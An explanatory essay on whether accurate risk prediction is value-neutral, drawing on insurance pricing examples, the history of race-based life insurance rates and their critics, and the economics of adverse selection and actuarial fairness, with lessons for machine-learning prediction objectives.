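# Is Accurate Risk Prediction a Value-Neutral Objective? The Insurance Debate and Its Lessons for AI

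## What accurate risk prediction is, and what it would mean for it to be neutral

Risk prediction means estimating, from known facts about a person, how likely a loss is and how much it will cost. Insurers use these estimates to set prices, and banks use them to decide on loans. Courts and employers increasingly get them from machine-learning models. Insurers that charge one group more than another usually defend the difference as accurate. They say that the group costs more to insure and that they are not judging the people in it. Critics answer that someone had to decide what to predict and which facts to use, and that someone has to pay for the result. People now have the same argument about AI, because accurate prediction is a common objective for AI systems and sounds neutral.

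Insurance is a good test case for that objective because insurers were applying probability to people commercially long before machine learning existed. Fröhlich and Williamson (2023), in *Insights From Insurance for Fair Machine Learning*, describe insurance as "the first commercial test of probability theory" and propose it as a model for the social position of machine learning. In their comparison, a policyholder's characteristics correspond to a model's inputs, the accident (or its absence) to the outcome, and the price of the policy to the prediction. If accurate prediction is neutral anywhere, one would expect it to be neutral in insurance, because an insurer that predicts too low pays out more than it takes in and so has a financial stake in accuracy.

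### One pool, two price lists

Suppose 1,000 drivers each buy a year of accident insurance. During the year, 100 of them make one claim each for 5,000, so the insurer pays out 500,000. The drivers form a pool, a group whose payments, called premiums, fund one another's losses. If the insurer charges everyone the same premium, it needs 500 from each driver to cover the claims.

The same figure comes from calculating one driver's expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, estimated from the facts available about that person. If the insurer can't tell the drivers apart, each has a 10% chance of a 5,000 claim, so each has an expected loss of 500. Nine hundred of the drivers actually cost nothing, and a hundred cost 5,000 each. The textbook chapter *Chapter 10 Premium Foundations* justifies pricing at the expected amount by the law of large numbers, which says that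 the average cost over many similar and independent risks comes close to that amount. Chance alone typically moves the yearly total by nearly 10% in a pool of 1,000 independent drivers, but by only about 1% in a pool of 100,000. Real insurers also charge for expenses and profit. Actuaries call the part that covers claims the pure premium, and all the prices in this example are pure premiums.

Community rating means charging everyone in a pool the same price, whatever their predicted loss. The term is most familiar from health insurance, and some versions allow limited price differences. The North Dakota Insurance Department's *health care reform glossary* describes an adjusted form in which premiums may vary with age, but the highest may be no more than double the lowest.

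Now suppose the insurer learns of a trait that half the drivers have. The 500 drivers with the trait made 70 of the claims, a rate of 14%. The 500 without it made 30, a rate of 6%. The insurer can charge each driver with the trait 700 and each driver without it 300. This is risk classification, which means sorting people into classes by predicted loss and charging each class its own price.

| Price list | Class | Drivers | Claims | Claim rate | Price | Income |
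|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price | Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 500 | 500,000 |
| Two prices | With the trait | 500 | 70 | 14% | 700 | 350,000 |
| Two prices | Without the trait | 500 | 30 | 6% | 300 | 150,000 |

Both price lists raise 500,000, and both match the data for the classes they use. The single price is the average of the class prices, weighted by the size of each class, so it is closer to the price for the larger class. *Chapter 8 Risk Classification*, another textbook chapter, describes a hypothetical health insurer with 9,550 customers, in which smokers average 0.0926 doctor visits a year, non-smokers 0.0746, and all customers together 0.0792. Since three-quarters of the customers do not smoke, a single price would raise non-smokers' premiums by only about 6% while cutting smokers' premiums by about 14%.

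Barry and Charpentier (2022) argue in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* that an insurer without competitors could charge everyone the same price, as long as it covered the claims. But if a rival offers the drivers without the trait a price of 300 and they all leave, the first insurer collects 250,000 from the remaining half at the old price of 500 and pays out 350,000. It must then either classify drivers by the trait too or raise its price.

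### What a predictive model estimates

A predictive model, whether a printed table or a neural network, estimates the average outcome among people who share the known facts, not something hidden inside each person. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin, 2026) uses separate notation for the two. Each policyholder has, in theory, a true mean cost, but nobody ever observes it, so the actuary can only aim to estimate the average cost given the features on file.

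The driver example shows why, since each driver either makes a claim that year or doesn't, and the 14% figure appears only when someone counts across 500 people. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that an insurer can therefore never compute the risk of a specific individual as such, but only that of "an individual characterized in a certain way". For a driver with the trait, 10% and 14% can both be correct, because 10% is the risk for a member of the pool and 14% is the risk for a member of the pool who has the trait.

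We therefore can't check a model's predicted probability for one person by measuring it, as we could check a predicted height. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) warns that people who treat a model's outputs as approximations of true individual probabilities tend to underrate the modelling choices behind those outputs.

Errors do show up in groups, and the basic group check is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, of the people given a risk of 14%, 14% suffer the event, and likewise for every other figure the forecaster uses. For prices, the people who pay a given premium must cost that premium on average:

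E[Y | P = p] = p, for every price p

Here Y is the cost of a driver's claims, P is the premium, and E[Y | P = p] is the average cost among drivers who pay p. Denuit and colleagues value the property because each group of drivers on the same premium then covers the cost of its own claims.

Both price lists pass the check. The drivers who pay 500 cost 500 on average, those who pay 700 cost 700, and those who pay 300 cost 300. The single price fails only if one checks the two halves separately, since the drivers with the trait pay 500 and cost 700. So the result depends on which groups one checks. Fröhlich and Williamson describe a spectrum from one group containing everybody to groups of one person each.

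Other measures of accuracy do separate the two lists. One common measure, the average squared gap between the price and the actual cost, is 2,250,000 for the single price and 2,210,000 for the two prices, so the two-price list is more accurate by a little under 2%. Almost all of the remaining error comes from luck or from causes that the insurer has not recorded. A defender of risk classification can reasonably say that an insurer who ignores the trait predicts worse, but needs a further argument to show that the insurer should charge anyone 700.

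### Three claims of neutrality

"Accurate prediction is neutral" can mean at least three things, and a person may accept one and reject another. The following sections test each in turn.

The idea of a neutral answer is that the true answer to a fixed question doesn't depend on anyone's values. Suppose the question is what share of the 500 drivers with the trait will make a claim next year. The insurer and a campaigner against the higher price may hope for different answers, but their hopes don't change how many drivers will claim. The estimate may still be wrong, since 70 claims from 500 drivers are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere between about 11% and 17%. More data will narrow that range, regardless of anyone's political opinions. The idea is harder to defend when the question is about one driver's own probability, a notion that, according to Fröhlich and Williamson, has no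 sound conceptual basis.

Neutral specification is the more ambitious claim that deciding what question to ask requires no value judgement. An insurer must, for example, choose the unit in which it measures risk. Car insurers have usually counted claims per car per year. *Premium Foundations* notes that miles driven might be a more accurate base, but that insurers long avoided it because mileage was hard to establish in advance and easy for customers to misstate. Devices that record mileage have removed much of that difficulty.

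Suppose that the drivers with the trait average 14,000 miles a year, the others average 6,000, and risk rises in proportion to distance. Each half now makes one claim per 100,000 miles, so drivers with the trait are more than twice as risky per year but equally risky per mile. Using the same correct count of 100 claims, an insurer that prices by the year would charge 700 to a driver with the trait who covers only 4,000 miles, while one that prices by the mile would charge 200.

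A defender of accuracy can reply that mileage predicts claims better than the trait does, so aiming for accuracy already leads the insurer to the right question. That is fair once the insurer has the mileage. But whether it should put a recording device in every car to get it depends partly on cost and privacy, which a measure of predictive error leaves out. Barry and Charpentier make the general point that actuaries had to choose their variables before any calculation, and that differences could go unnoticed if the data that would reveal them wasn't collected.

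The actuarial profession has come close to acknowledging this. *Risk Classification*, a draft standard for American actuaries that the Actuarial Standards Board approved for comment in September 2023, requires a rational explanation of the link between a characteristic and the risk, but not proof that one causes the other. Under the draft, whether a characteristic is appropriate may also depend on societal, regulatory and industry practices.

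Developers must also choose which outcome to predict. A driver who pays for small repairs privately has accidents but makes no claims, so a model that predicts claims will rank that driver differently from one that predicts accidents. People who build predictive systems routinely face such choices. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of the analyses that large language models write, cites ethnographic research which found that data scientists settle on prediction targets through judgement and negotiation.

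Even if everyone agrees on the question and on the answer of 14% and 6% per year, they can still dispute the claim of neutral use, which is that acting on the answer favours no contested view of who should bear which costs. When the insurer moves from one price to two, 500 drivers pay 200 more each and 500 pay 200 less. This shifts 100,000 a year in premiums from the second group to the first without changing the total. Someone who starts from the two prices will say that community rating forces safer drivers to subsidise riskier ones, while someone who starts from the single price will say that classification takes away a protection drivers used to share. We cannot determine from the claim rates which starting point is right.

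The two camps disagree partly because they mean different things by "fair". Avraham (2018), in *Discrimination and insurance*, explains that for actuaries and economists a fair premium is one that reflects the customer's risk, a principle called actuarial fairness. Egalitarians mean that insurers should not use characteristics whose use is morally repugnant, such as race, even when these help predict risk.

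Many defenders of accuracy separate a prediction from its use, and would readily concede that the use is not neutral. Denuit and colleagues distinguish an insurer's technical premium, its best internal estimate of cost, from its commercial premium, which is what the customer pays. They hold that the technical premium should be as accurate as possible and that questions of fairness apply only to the commercial premium. An insurer can estimate a driver's cost at 700, charge 500, and record the difference as a transfer from other customers. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, reach a similar view from computer science. They argue that "fair" properly describes the whole decision system and not the prediction, because a bank's loan decision depends on the interest rate and the bank's business strategy as well as on the chance of repayment.

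Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, makes an economic argument for the same division of labour. He sets out conditions under which it is best to train a model to learn calibrated probabilities and apply preferences afterwards, whatever decision the user later faces. The result depends on users being able to turn probabilities into good decisions, and Gans shows that building preferences into the model can be better when they struggle to do so. He also concedes that "preference-free" does not fully specify a training objective.

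Fröhlich and Williamson doubt that prediction and use can be separated so cleanly, because a premium can change the behaviour it is meant to predict. If a hundred of the riskier drivers sell their cars because of a price of 700, the insurer's prices will have changed the pool that next year's claims come from.

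## Race-based life insurance tables and their critics, 1881 to the 1960s

One of the earliest American disputes over risk classification concerned the use of race in life insurance for the poor. During the 1870s, Prudential, Metropolitan Life and other companies began selling small policies, known as industrial insurance, to cover the costs of a last illness and a burial. Agents went door to door collecting a few cents a week for each member of a household. Heen (2009) recounts in *Ending Jim Crow Life Insurance Rates* that Prudential and Metropolitan Life at first charged Black and white customers the same.

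In March 1881 Prudential's secretary, John Dryden, told agents that new policies for Black adults would pay out a third less for the same weekly premium, and that premiums for Black children would go up. He cited "the excessive mortality prevailing" among Black customers. Metropolitan had stopped insuring Black people, and when it resumed later that year it paid them two-thirds of what it paid white customers. Getting two-thirds of the cover for the same premium means paying 50% more per dollar of cover. Metropolitan's historian later maintained that the company had considered only the risk of death and that there was "proof that color had nothing to do with it".

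### Chappelle's bill and the laws that followed

In 1884 Julius Chappelle, a Black Massachusetts legislator born in South Carolina before the Civil War, proposed a bill to forbid the practice. Ochigame (2020), in *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness*, draws on the historian Dan Bouk to describe the debate. The bill's opponents cited death statistics. Chappelle and his allies answered by pointing to Black Americans' future prospects and their potential to achieve equality, and the bill passed.

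On this account, Chappelle did not need to dispute his opponents' statistics on past deaths, because his argument was about the lives that people less than twenty years out of slavery could go on to lead.

The law survives in amended form as the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 122*. It forbids a life insurer to charge a Black customer more than a white customer "of the same age, sex, general condition of health and prospect of longevity". An insurer could still charge more for a weak heart. It could not treat race as evidence of a short life, because a Black applicant it refused could demand a doctor's certificate that the grounds for refusal would apply equally to a white person.

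Connecticut passed a similar law in 1887, Ohio in 1889, New York in 1891, Michigan in 1893, Minnesota in 1895 and New Jersey in 1902. Rhode Island had one by 1894 but repealed it before 1906.

These laws regulated prices but did not require companies to seek customers. According to Heen, most insurers told their agents not to solicit Black business in those states, and Prudential stopped soliciting it anywhere. Metropolitan returned to this business in 1894, after deciding that it could charge Black customers the standard rate if each passed a full medical examination. In 1907, however, new tables again showed much higher Black mortality, and the company moved many Black customers to separate "substandard" plans. Its historian wrote that continuing to charge everyone the same "would have been discrimination against the whites". Metropolitan paid its agents no commission for selling standard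 policies to Black customers. New York banned unequal commissions in 1935, and Metropolitan responded by no longer soliciting Black customers there. Black-owned companies, 67 of which were in business in 1939, served much of the market that the white companies had abandoned.

### Hoffman's death rates and what he inferred from them

In *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* (1896), Prudential's statistician Frederick Hoffman assembled the statistical case for treating Black people as worse risks. He presented himself as neutral, writing that because he was German by birth, he was free of the personal bias that might have made impartial treatment difficult. He printed his tables so that readers could reach their own conclusions.

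Hoffman's central figures came from ten southern cities between 1890 and 1894. White residents died at a rate of 20.12 per 1,000 a year and Black residents at 32.61, which is 62% higher. He warned that overall death rates mislead when one group is older than the other, and for several cities he compared the races age by age. Black mortality was higher at almost every age, and the gap was especially wide among children. But the ten cities held only about 416,000 of the 7.5 million Black people counted in the 1890 census, or less than 6%. Hoffman asserted that Black mortality was higher in the countryside too, but acknowledged that most of the available statistics covered only large cities.

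He then concluded that the explanation for the rates lay "not in the conditions of life but in race and heredity", and he expected the Black population to die out. An essay on the history website Bunk reports that he also concluded from "the plain language of the facts" that Black Americans had been better off enslaved. His tables could not support either conclusion, because they sorted deaths by race without comparing people who lived in similar conditions. Heen notes that his later work did link cancer and tuberculosis in the general population to social and environmental conditions.

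An insurer setting a price for one year needs to know only the death rate, not its cause. Industrial policies, however, kept the same premium for as long as they ran, so a company selling one in 1896 had to predict death rates decades ahead. A gap between Black and white death rates caused by bad housing might shrink, but one caused by heredity would persist. The theory of race traits thus gave Prudential a long-range forecast as well as a justification for unequal rates. *Race and Mortality* (1902), a journal note, reported that Hoffman drew on the theory to advise insurers that it would be "the height of folly" to grant the two races equal rates. According to Heen, Hoffman's book also made it harder for Black-owned insurers to raise capital.

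### The replies of Miller and Du Bois

Kelly Miller, a mathematician at Howard University, answered in 1897 with *A Review of Hoffman's Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro*. He began with the 1890 census, which showed that the Black population had grown by only 13.5% in a decade. Growth per decade had fallen gradually from about 30% to 22% over seventy years, then apparently fell by as much again in ten years of peace and prosperity. Miller argued that an observation that breaks so sharply with a steady pattern is suspect. A Texas senator had estimated from school censuses that the count missed 240,000 people in Alabama alone, and Miller thought that errors in the South would fall mainly on Black residents.

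He added that even the official figures didn't show a race in decline. The white population had grown by 11.6 million, but immigration accounted for about half of that. Without immigrants, the white population grew by 13.35%, slightly less than the Black population.

Hoffman had defended the census by arguing that its age distribution looked sound, which he considered the most sensitive test available. An undercount would also have inflated his death rates, since a death rate is deaths divided by population. But it could hardly have produced the whole gap between the Black and white rates in the ten cities. For that, the census would have had to miss 38% of the cities' Black residents.

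Miller had better evidence against the claim about heredity. He compared the Black death rate with the rates of other populations and with earlier Black death rates.

| Population | Period | Deaths per 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| White residents of ten southern cities | 1890–94 | 20.1 |
| Black residents of the same cities | 1890–94 | 32.6 |
| White residents of New Orleans | 1849–60 | 59.6 |
| White residents of Savannah | 1856–60 | 37.2 |
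| Residents of Munich | Reported in 1880 | 33.4 |
| Black residents of the District of Columbia | 1876 | 40.8 |
| Black residents of the District of Columbia | 1896 | 29.5 |
| Black soldiers in the US Army | 1883–92 | 9.1 |
| Black soldiers in the US Army | 1895 | 5.0 |

A death rate above 30 per 1,000 did not show that a race was doomed, since Munich's rate was also that high. White southerners had once had an even higher death rate, and Miller credited better sanitation with lowering it. Black death rates were already falling in most of the cities for which he had figures. In Memphis the rate fell from 43.0 to 21.1 in about ten years, although in Charleston it barely changed.

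The army figures came closest to a fair test of heredity, because Black and white soldiers were of similar age and health, ate the same food and did the same work. In 1895 the Black soldiers had the lower death rate. That difference may be due in good part to chance, since it comes from a single year in a small force, and an insurer can learn little about its average customer from healthy recruits. Still, an inborn weakness of the kind Hoffman described should have been visible among soldiers too.

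Miller blamed living conditions. Families had moved from drafty country cabins into crowded alley tenements with a single door and windows that they kept shut, and he thought lung disease was the inevitable result. He also cited Hoffman's own book as evidence, since it stated that half of the Black children who died had never received medical attention. Hoffman hadn't made the decisive comparison, which was with white people living in the same poverty. John Billings, who directed the census work on vital statistics, expected that the white tenement poor would also show high mortality if anyone could count them separately.

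The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois also reviewed Hoffman's book in 1897. In an essay from the same period, *The Study of the Negro Problems*, he described a social problem as "a relation between conditions and action" that varies with the group, the time and the place. On that view, death rates from cities in the 1890s describe the people in those cities at that time and can't establish a permanent racial trait.

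Later censuses supported him. Du Bois (1912), in *Vital Statistics*, used them to correct a writer who had misreported the Black death rate. The rate had fallen from 32.4 per 1,000 in 1890 to 30.2 in 1900 in the parts of the country that registered deaths, and from 28.4 in 1901–05 to 26.2 in 1908 in a selected group of cities. These figures undermined the prediction of extinction, though even the 1908 rate was well above the white rate in Hoffman's ten cities.

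### Which objections better data could answer

One objection in these texts is that the average is wrong, because the census may have missed people and city dwellers may not resemble the rural majority. Better data can answer this objection, and largely did so in the insurers' favour. In 1939 a committee reporting to the state insurance commissioners found that mortality among Black industrial policyholders was on average 83% higher than among white ones, and more than twice as high between the ages of 10 and 40. Heen cites the committee's finding that both groups had been living longer, which left the gap between them about as wide as before.

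Another objection is that Hoffman's average was right but he misread its cause. Better data can settle this too, but the answer may not change next year's price, since a customer who dies of bad housing costs the insurer as much as one who dies of bad heredity. The cause does matter for long-range forecasts and for the choice of variables. An insurer that recorded housing, occupation and medical care might predict deaths better than one that recorded race, much as mileage predicted better than the unnamed trait in the driver example. A defender of accuracy can therefore accept everything Miller said about causes and treat it as advice for building a better model.

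The industrial insurers charged by race but not by sex, even though the mortality gap between the sexes was larger at some ages. In Metropolitan's own figures for 1911 to 1916, white men aged 35 to 44 died at a rate 72% above that of white women, while Black men died at a rate 20% above that of white men. Among younger adults, the racial gap was larger. Sex became a disputed rating variable only later. Heen concludes that the insurers treated white men as the norm and ignored mortality gaps that did not match the existing social hierarchy.

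Chappelle objected that race should not set the price even if the average is right. Mortality data cannot resolve that objection, just as claim rates could not settle which of the drivers' two price lists was fair. Metropolitan's historian called equal premiums discrimination against white people, while the Massachusetts legislators called unequal premiums discrimination against Black people, and both could have accepted the same death rates. Chappelle also predicted that Black Americans would come to live as white Americans did, and the figures from 1939 show how slowly that was happening. But the justification for the law he won did not depend on that prediction coming true. Another defense of the law, which philosophers have since developed, is that higher premiums would have charged people more because of hardships that discrimination had already imposed on them.

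### How race left the rate tables

Civil rights groups began pressing Metropolitan and other white insurers during the 1930s, and in 1947 a union of office workers campaigned against the insurers' racial rules. The next year Metropolitan equalised future death benefits on its existing industrial policies and closed its substandard plans to new customers. Mortality still differed by race, but it had improved for everyone, so, as Heen explains, companies could equalise rates as part of a general reduction, without raising anyone's premiums. White customers received a smaller reduction than separate tables would have given them.

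The courts played a smaller part. In 1949 Wisconsin's state-run life insurance fund turned down a student named James Rancher because he was Black. The state's insurance commissioner pointed out that mortality among insured Black people was about 150% of that among insured white people. In *Lange v. Rancher* (1953) the state's supreme court ruled that the fund had to assess him by the standards it applied to white applicants. The judges cited evidence that some Black applicants, if properly screened, would have the same mortality as white people, but their ruling bound only the state fund.

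In 1961 a committee of company actuaries presented regulators with a single industrial mortality table for all races. They had built it from the deaths of white policyholders at eighteen companies and then added a margin, partly to allow for the racial mix of each insurer's customers. The table ended separate prices by race, but race still affected the price everyone paid.

The committee's stated reason was that practice had already changed, with companies increasingly using the same policies for white and non-white customers and selling more of them to non-white customers. It did not claim that the mortality gap had closed, and it warned that overall mortality might rise as the share of non-white customers grew. Heen attributes the change to pressure from the civil rights movement, a changing market, and scientists' rejection of biological theories of race after the Second World War, which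 made it hard to keep presenting the gap as natural. That explanation fits the timing, but it is largely inferred from events rather than from insurers' own statements.

Some insurers kept charging race-based premiums on policies sold before the new table. State regulators found 22 companies still doing so in a 1988 survey of life insurers. In 2000 the insurer American General agreed to pay $206 million, mainly to Black policyholders in five southern states and their heirs. Some of these policyholders were still paying up to a third more than white customers that year.

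## How accuracy became a standard of fairness, 1963 to the early 1980s

While life insurers were removing race from their tables, economists were developing a theory of why competing insurers classify customers who differ in risk. The theory was about markets, not justice. But by the end of the 1970s, insurers under attack from civil rights and feminist groups were arguing that a price matched to a customer's expected loss is also the fair price.

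### The actuarially fair premium

The economist Kenneth Arrow laid much of the groundwork in a 1963 article on medical care. He assumed that people are risk-averse, that is, they prefer a certain income to an uncertain one with the same average. A risk-averse person whose medical bills average 500 a year will therefore want a policy that covers them all for a premium of 500. An insurer takes on little risk by selling such policies to many people whose bills are independent of each other. Arrow concluded that "the welfare case for insurance policies of all sorts is overwhelming".

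Arrow called a policy at this price actuarially fair. "Fair" means roughly what it means in gambling, where a bet is fair if neither side can expect to come out ahead. A price can be fair in this sense whether or not customers deserve their illnesses or can afford the premium. Customers will pay somewhat more than the fair price, and the difference can go toward insurers' expenses. In 1958 expenses took 51.6% of the premiums on individual health policies but only 9.5% on group policies. Arrow considered this gap a very strong argument for widespread plans, including compulsory ones.

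Arrow wrote that when customers differ in risk, insurance needs "a maximum possible discrimination of risks" to achieve its full social benefit, so groups with more illness should pay more. Blue Cross and similar health plans tended instead to charge everyone the same, which in effect moved income from healthy people to sick ones. Arrow thought they could not have done this in a genuinely competitive market, because rivals would have attracted the healthy customers with lower premiums.

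The libertarian Cato Institute's *Health Care Incentives Matter* cites this passage as weakening the case for a rule in the 2010 US Affordable Care Act that stops insurers from charging people more for existing illnesses. But in his next paragraph Arrow gave a reason for charging everyone the same. He pointed out that such a plan insures its members against a change in their health that would otherwise move them into a more expensive class. He compared it to level-premium life insurance, whose price does not rise as the customer ages.

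### How a shared price can unravel

Arrow said little about what customers know that insurers don't. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, built a theory on that gap, using the example of second-hand cars. Owners know how good their cars are, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Suppose cars are worth between 0 and 2 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. The same happens at any other price, so nobody buys a car, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

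Akerlof argued that health insurance for older people fails in the same way. As the price rises, the people who still apply are those most certain they will need treatment, so the price has to rise again. In a 1956 survey, 63% of Americans aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65 did. The figures fit the theory, but retirement may explain much of the difference, because most medical insurance came through group plans that favoured people healthy enough to work.

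Economists call this problem adverse selection. When everyone faces one price, people who know they are high risks buy more insurance and people who know they are low risks buy less. This doesn't always destroy the market. Suppose five people have expected losses of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500, and each will pay up to 20% more than their own expected loss for full cover. An insurer that can't tell them apart begins by charging the average, 300. The first two will pay at most 120 and 240, so they leave. The remaining three cost 400 on average, so the price rises to 400 and the third person, who will pay at most 360, also leaves. The last two cost 450 on average, which both will pay, so the price settles there.

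| Most each person will pay | Who leaves, by expected loss | Final price | Who stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% above expected loss | 100 and 200, then 300, then 400 | 500 | 500 |
| 20% above expected loss | 100 and 200, then 300 | 450 | 400 and 500 |
| Double the expected loss | 100 | 350 | 200, 300, 400 and 500 |

The outcome thus depends on how much people value cover. In the 20% case, the single price benefits only the person with the highest risk. The three with the lowest risks go without insurance they would have bought at a price matching their own risk, and the fourth pays 450 instead of 400. If people value cover at double their expected loss, one person drops out, the next two pay more than they would under risk classification, and the two with the highest risks save 50 and 150. How strongly real customers react has to be measured, and these papers did little measuring.

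### Why competing insurers classify

In the five-person example, the insurer can change only the price. Real insurers can also vary the amount of cover, and Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, showed that this makes a shared price even harder to sustain. Of the 1,000 drivers in the first section, half have a 14% chance of a 5,000 claim and half have a 6% chance. Suppose the drivers know which half they belong to, the insurers can't find out, and every insurer sells full cover for 500.

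A rival then offers 4,000 of cover for 380. Drivers who switch save 120 and give up 1,000 of cover, which is worth about 60 in expected claims to the safer drivers and 140 to the riskier ones. The safer drivers switch and the riskier ones stay, unless the safer drivers are unusually averse to risk, in which case a smaller cut in cover would attract them. The rival collects 380 from customers who cost 240 on average, while the original insurers still charge 500 to drivers who now cost them 700. Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that, under their assumptions, some rival policy can draw the safer drivers away from any pooled policy in this way.

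They also worked out the only arrangement that could be stable. The riskier drivers buy full cover for 700. The safer drivers buy cover at their own cheaper rate, but insurers must limit the amount so that the riskier drivers won't want it. The limit depends on how averse people are to risk. If each driver has 10,000 in savings and values money according to the logarithm of their wealth (a standard way to represent risk aversion), the limit is about 1,340, or little more than a quarter of the loss. The riskier drivers gain nothing from this restriction. Rothschild and Stiglitz observed that if high-risk customers admitted to being high-risk, everyone could be made better off "without anyone being worse off". A free test that revealed the trait would have the same effect, which is one of the best arguments for classification.

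They were also disturbed to find that sometimes no arrangement in their model is stable. If only 5% of the drivers were high risks, full cover for everyone would cost 320 each. Safer drivers with the same savings and attitude to risk as before would rather pay that than settle for 1,340 of cover, so a pooled policy would displace the separate ones. A rival could then break up the pool. The economist Charles Wilson showed that a pool can survive if insurers expect competitors to withdraw policies that start losing money. Rothschild and Stiglitz doubted that a single firm in a competitive market would think that far ahead.

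They also assumed that insurers know each customer's total cover. About forty years later, Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko let customers and firms choose what to disclose. In their model there is always a stable outcome, in which everyone buys a pooled policy and high-risk customers buy extra cover elsewhere at a price that reflects their risk. The claim that competition makes pooling impossible is therefore a result about one model, not a general law of insurance.

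Still, the theory convincingly explains why competing insurers classify when they can. It also fits the history in Caley Horan's *Self-Surveillance and The Voluntary Surrender of Personal Data*, which describes how many American insurers refined their risk categories after the Second World War in response to growing competition.

The argument depends on customers knowing something about their own risk and acting on it, though they needn't know much. Rothschild and Stiglitz required only that people with different risks differ in some way that affects what they buy, and that insurers discover the link. The argument also depends on people being able to choose whether to buy insurance and how much. *Economic Effects of Risk Classification Bans* (Dionne and Rothschild, 2014) shows that if everyone must buy the same full cover, and insurers and customers have the same information, a ban on classification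 only changes who pays. Under that requirement, the five people would each pay 300 and nobody could leave.

Akerlof himself used adverse selection to argue for Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, rather than for finer classification. He wrote that everyone in the market might be willing to pay the expected cost of their own care, yet no company could afford to sell them a policy. Someone who accepts the theory can therefore support either risk-based prices or compulsory insurance.

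### Who gains when insurers classify

Economists next asked whether classification makes people better off overall. In *Categorizing Risks in the Insurance Industry*, Hoy (1982) examined categories that predict risk imperfectly, as most real ones do. He found that classification benefits some people and harms nobody only if the market starts with separate policies and no group subsidises another, as in the Rothschild and Stiglitz outcome. If it starts with a shared price, classification removes a subsidy, and people in the more expensive category lose, including any low-risk people placed in it.

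In 1986 Keith Crocker and Arthur Snow reached a conclusion more favourable to insurers. As *The Efficiency of Categorical Discrimination in Insurance Markets* (2011) summarises it, banning categories such as sex or race is inefficient whenever insurers can sort people at no cost. According to *The efficiency of voluntary risk classification in insurance markets*, this differs from Hoy's finding because Hoy compared the outcomes markets would actually reach, whereas Crocker and Snow compared everything a society could achieve with and without the categories.

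A tax example illustrates their reasoning. Suppose the government lets insurers charge the two groups of drivers 700 and 300, then taxes each cheap policy by 200 and uses the money to subsidize the expensive ones. Everyone pays 500, as they would under a ban. But insurers can now tell the groups apart, so they no longer need to limit anyone's cover to keep riskier drivers away. Classification combined with taxes can therefore match a ban and sometimes improve on it.

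That argument depends on the taxes, because without them the riskier drivers are worse off. Filipova and Hoy (2009), in *Impact of Genetic Testing on Surveillance and Prevention*, add that the government would have to keep adjusting such taxes as new genetic tests appeared. In their rough summary of the research, a ban may raise welfare when high-risk people are few, because subsidising them then costs everyone else little, but it does harm when they are numerous enough for the market to split into separate policies.

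A ban on classification may raise welfare because it protects people from the risk Arrow described, that of moving into a costlier class. A driver who doesn't yet know which half of the 1,000 they belong to faces an even chance of paying 300 or 700 under classification, but would pay 500 for certain under a single price. A risk-averse driver will prefer the single price, provided enough people stay in the pool to keep it at 500.

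How much they prefer it depends on the stakes. For a driver with 10,000 in savings and the attitude to risk assumed earlier, avoiding the gamble is worth only about 2. If the premiums were ten times higher, at 3,000 and 7,000, it would be worth about 417. The argument is therefore strongest where a diagnosis could make insurance ruinously expensive. Dionne and Rothschild note that there is no well-developed market for insurance against the results of a medical test.

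A driver who already knows they are in the safer half has no such reason to support a ban. The same person could reasonably prefer a single price before learning their risk and classification afterwards, while accepting the same claim rates throughout. Deciding which preference should count requires deciding whether to judge the rules from before or after people learn their risk, and that is a question about fairness.

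Most of these models also treat a person's risk as fixed. Akerlof had noticed a problem with this kind of assumption in hiring. He argued that an employer who uses race as an indicator of schooling and ability may be maximising profit without any prejudice. But if employers judge black workers by the group's average, workers who get more training mostly raise that average rather than their own pay, so they have little reason to train. Accurate prediction can therefore help preserve the difference between groups that it relies on.

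### The insurers' campaign and the actuaries' case

Outside the economics journals, insurance classification became a civil rights issue in the 1970s. Activists objected to redlining, in which insurers refused or restricted cover in particular neighbourhoods, and women's groups campaigned for "unisex" rates, which would be the same for men and women. In May 1978, two senators and the head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division wrote statements on discrimination in insurance, which the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights collected.

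According to Ochigame, who relies here on Horan's research, insurers protected themselves by promoting the idea of actuarial fairness. Their advertisements and campaigns presented classification as an apolitical process based on objective calculation, and fairness as a technical matter that activists were not equipped to judge. In Ochigame's reading, this reduced discrimination to inaccurate prediction, so nobody could object if the figures were right, and nobody had to discuss whether private companies should sort people by risk at all. MIT News, describing Horan's book *Insurance Era*, reports that the industry had won the argument over unisex rates by the early 1980s.

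In *Hunter vs. Insurance Companies*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader reports that at least nineteen major insurers funded a Committee for Fair Insurance Rates, which spent more than $1 million opposing two bills in Congress that would have abolished rates based on sex. The companies predicted that women would pay $360 million more for life insurance under the bills. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The High Cost of Unisex Insurance* warned that the bills could cost some women thousands of dollars in extra premiums. These forecasts may well have been sound, but they appealed to voters' views about who should pay, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that pricing was merely technical.

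Actuaries were more candid among themselves. The Society of Actuaries' *Risk Classification Policy Issues* (1981) records a panel at which actuaries, an insurance company lawyer and a regulator discussed the criticism. Jay Ripps, an actuary, said the profession's position was that prices based on "objective, statistically proven estimators of cost" are fair to the individual. Lambert Trowbridge said from the floor that it was hard to argue against the principle that insurers should treat equals equally and unequals unequally.

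This is a serious moral argument, because under such a rule two customers with the same expected loss pay the same, whatever the company thinks of them, and outsiders can check the prices against the claims. Part of the rule was already law in New York, which prohibited unfair discrimination in life insurance "between individuals of the same class and of equal expectation of life". Mavis Walters, who worked for an insurance ratings organisation, added that nobody can measure an individual's risk perfectly, so grouping similar people is the nearest an insurer can come to treating each one fairly.

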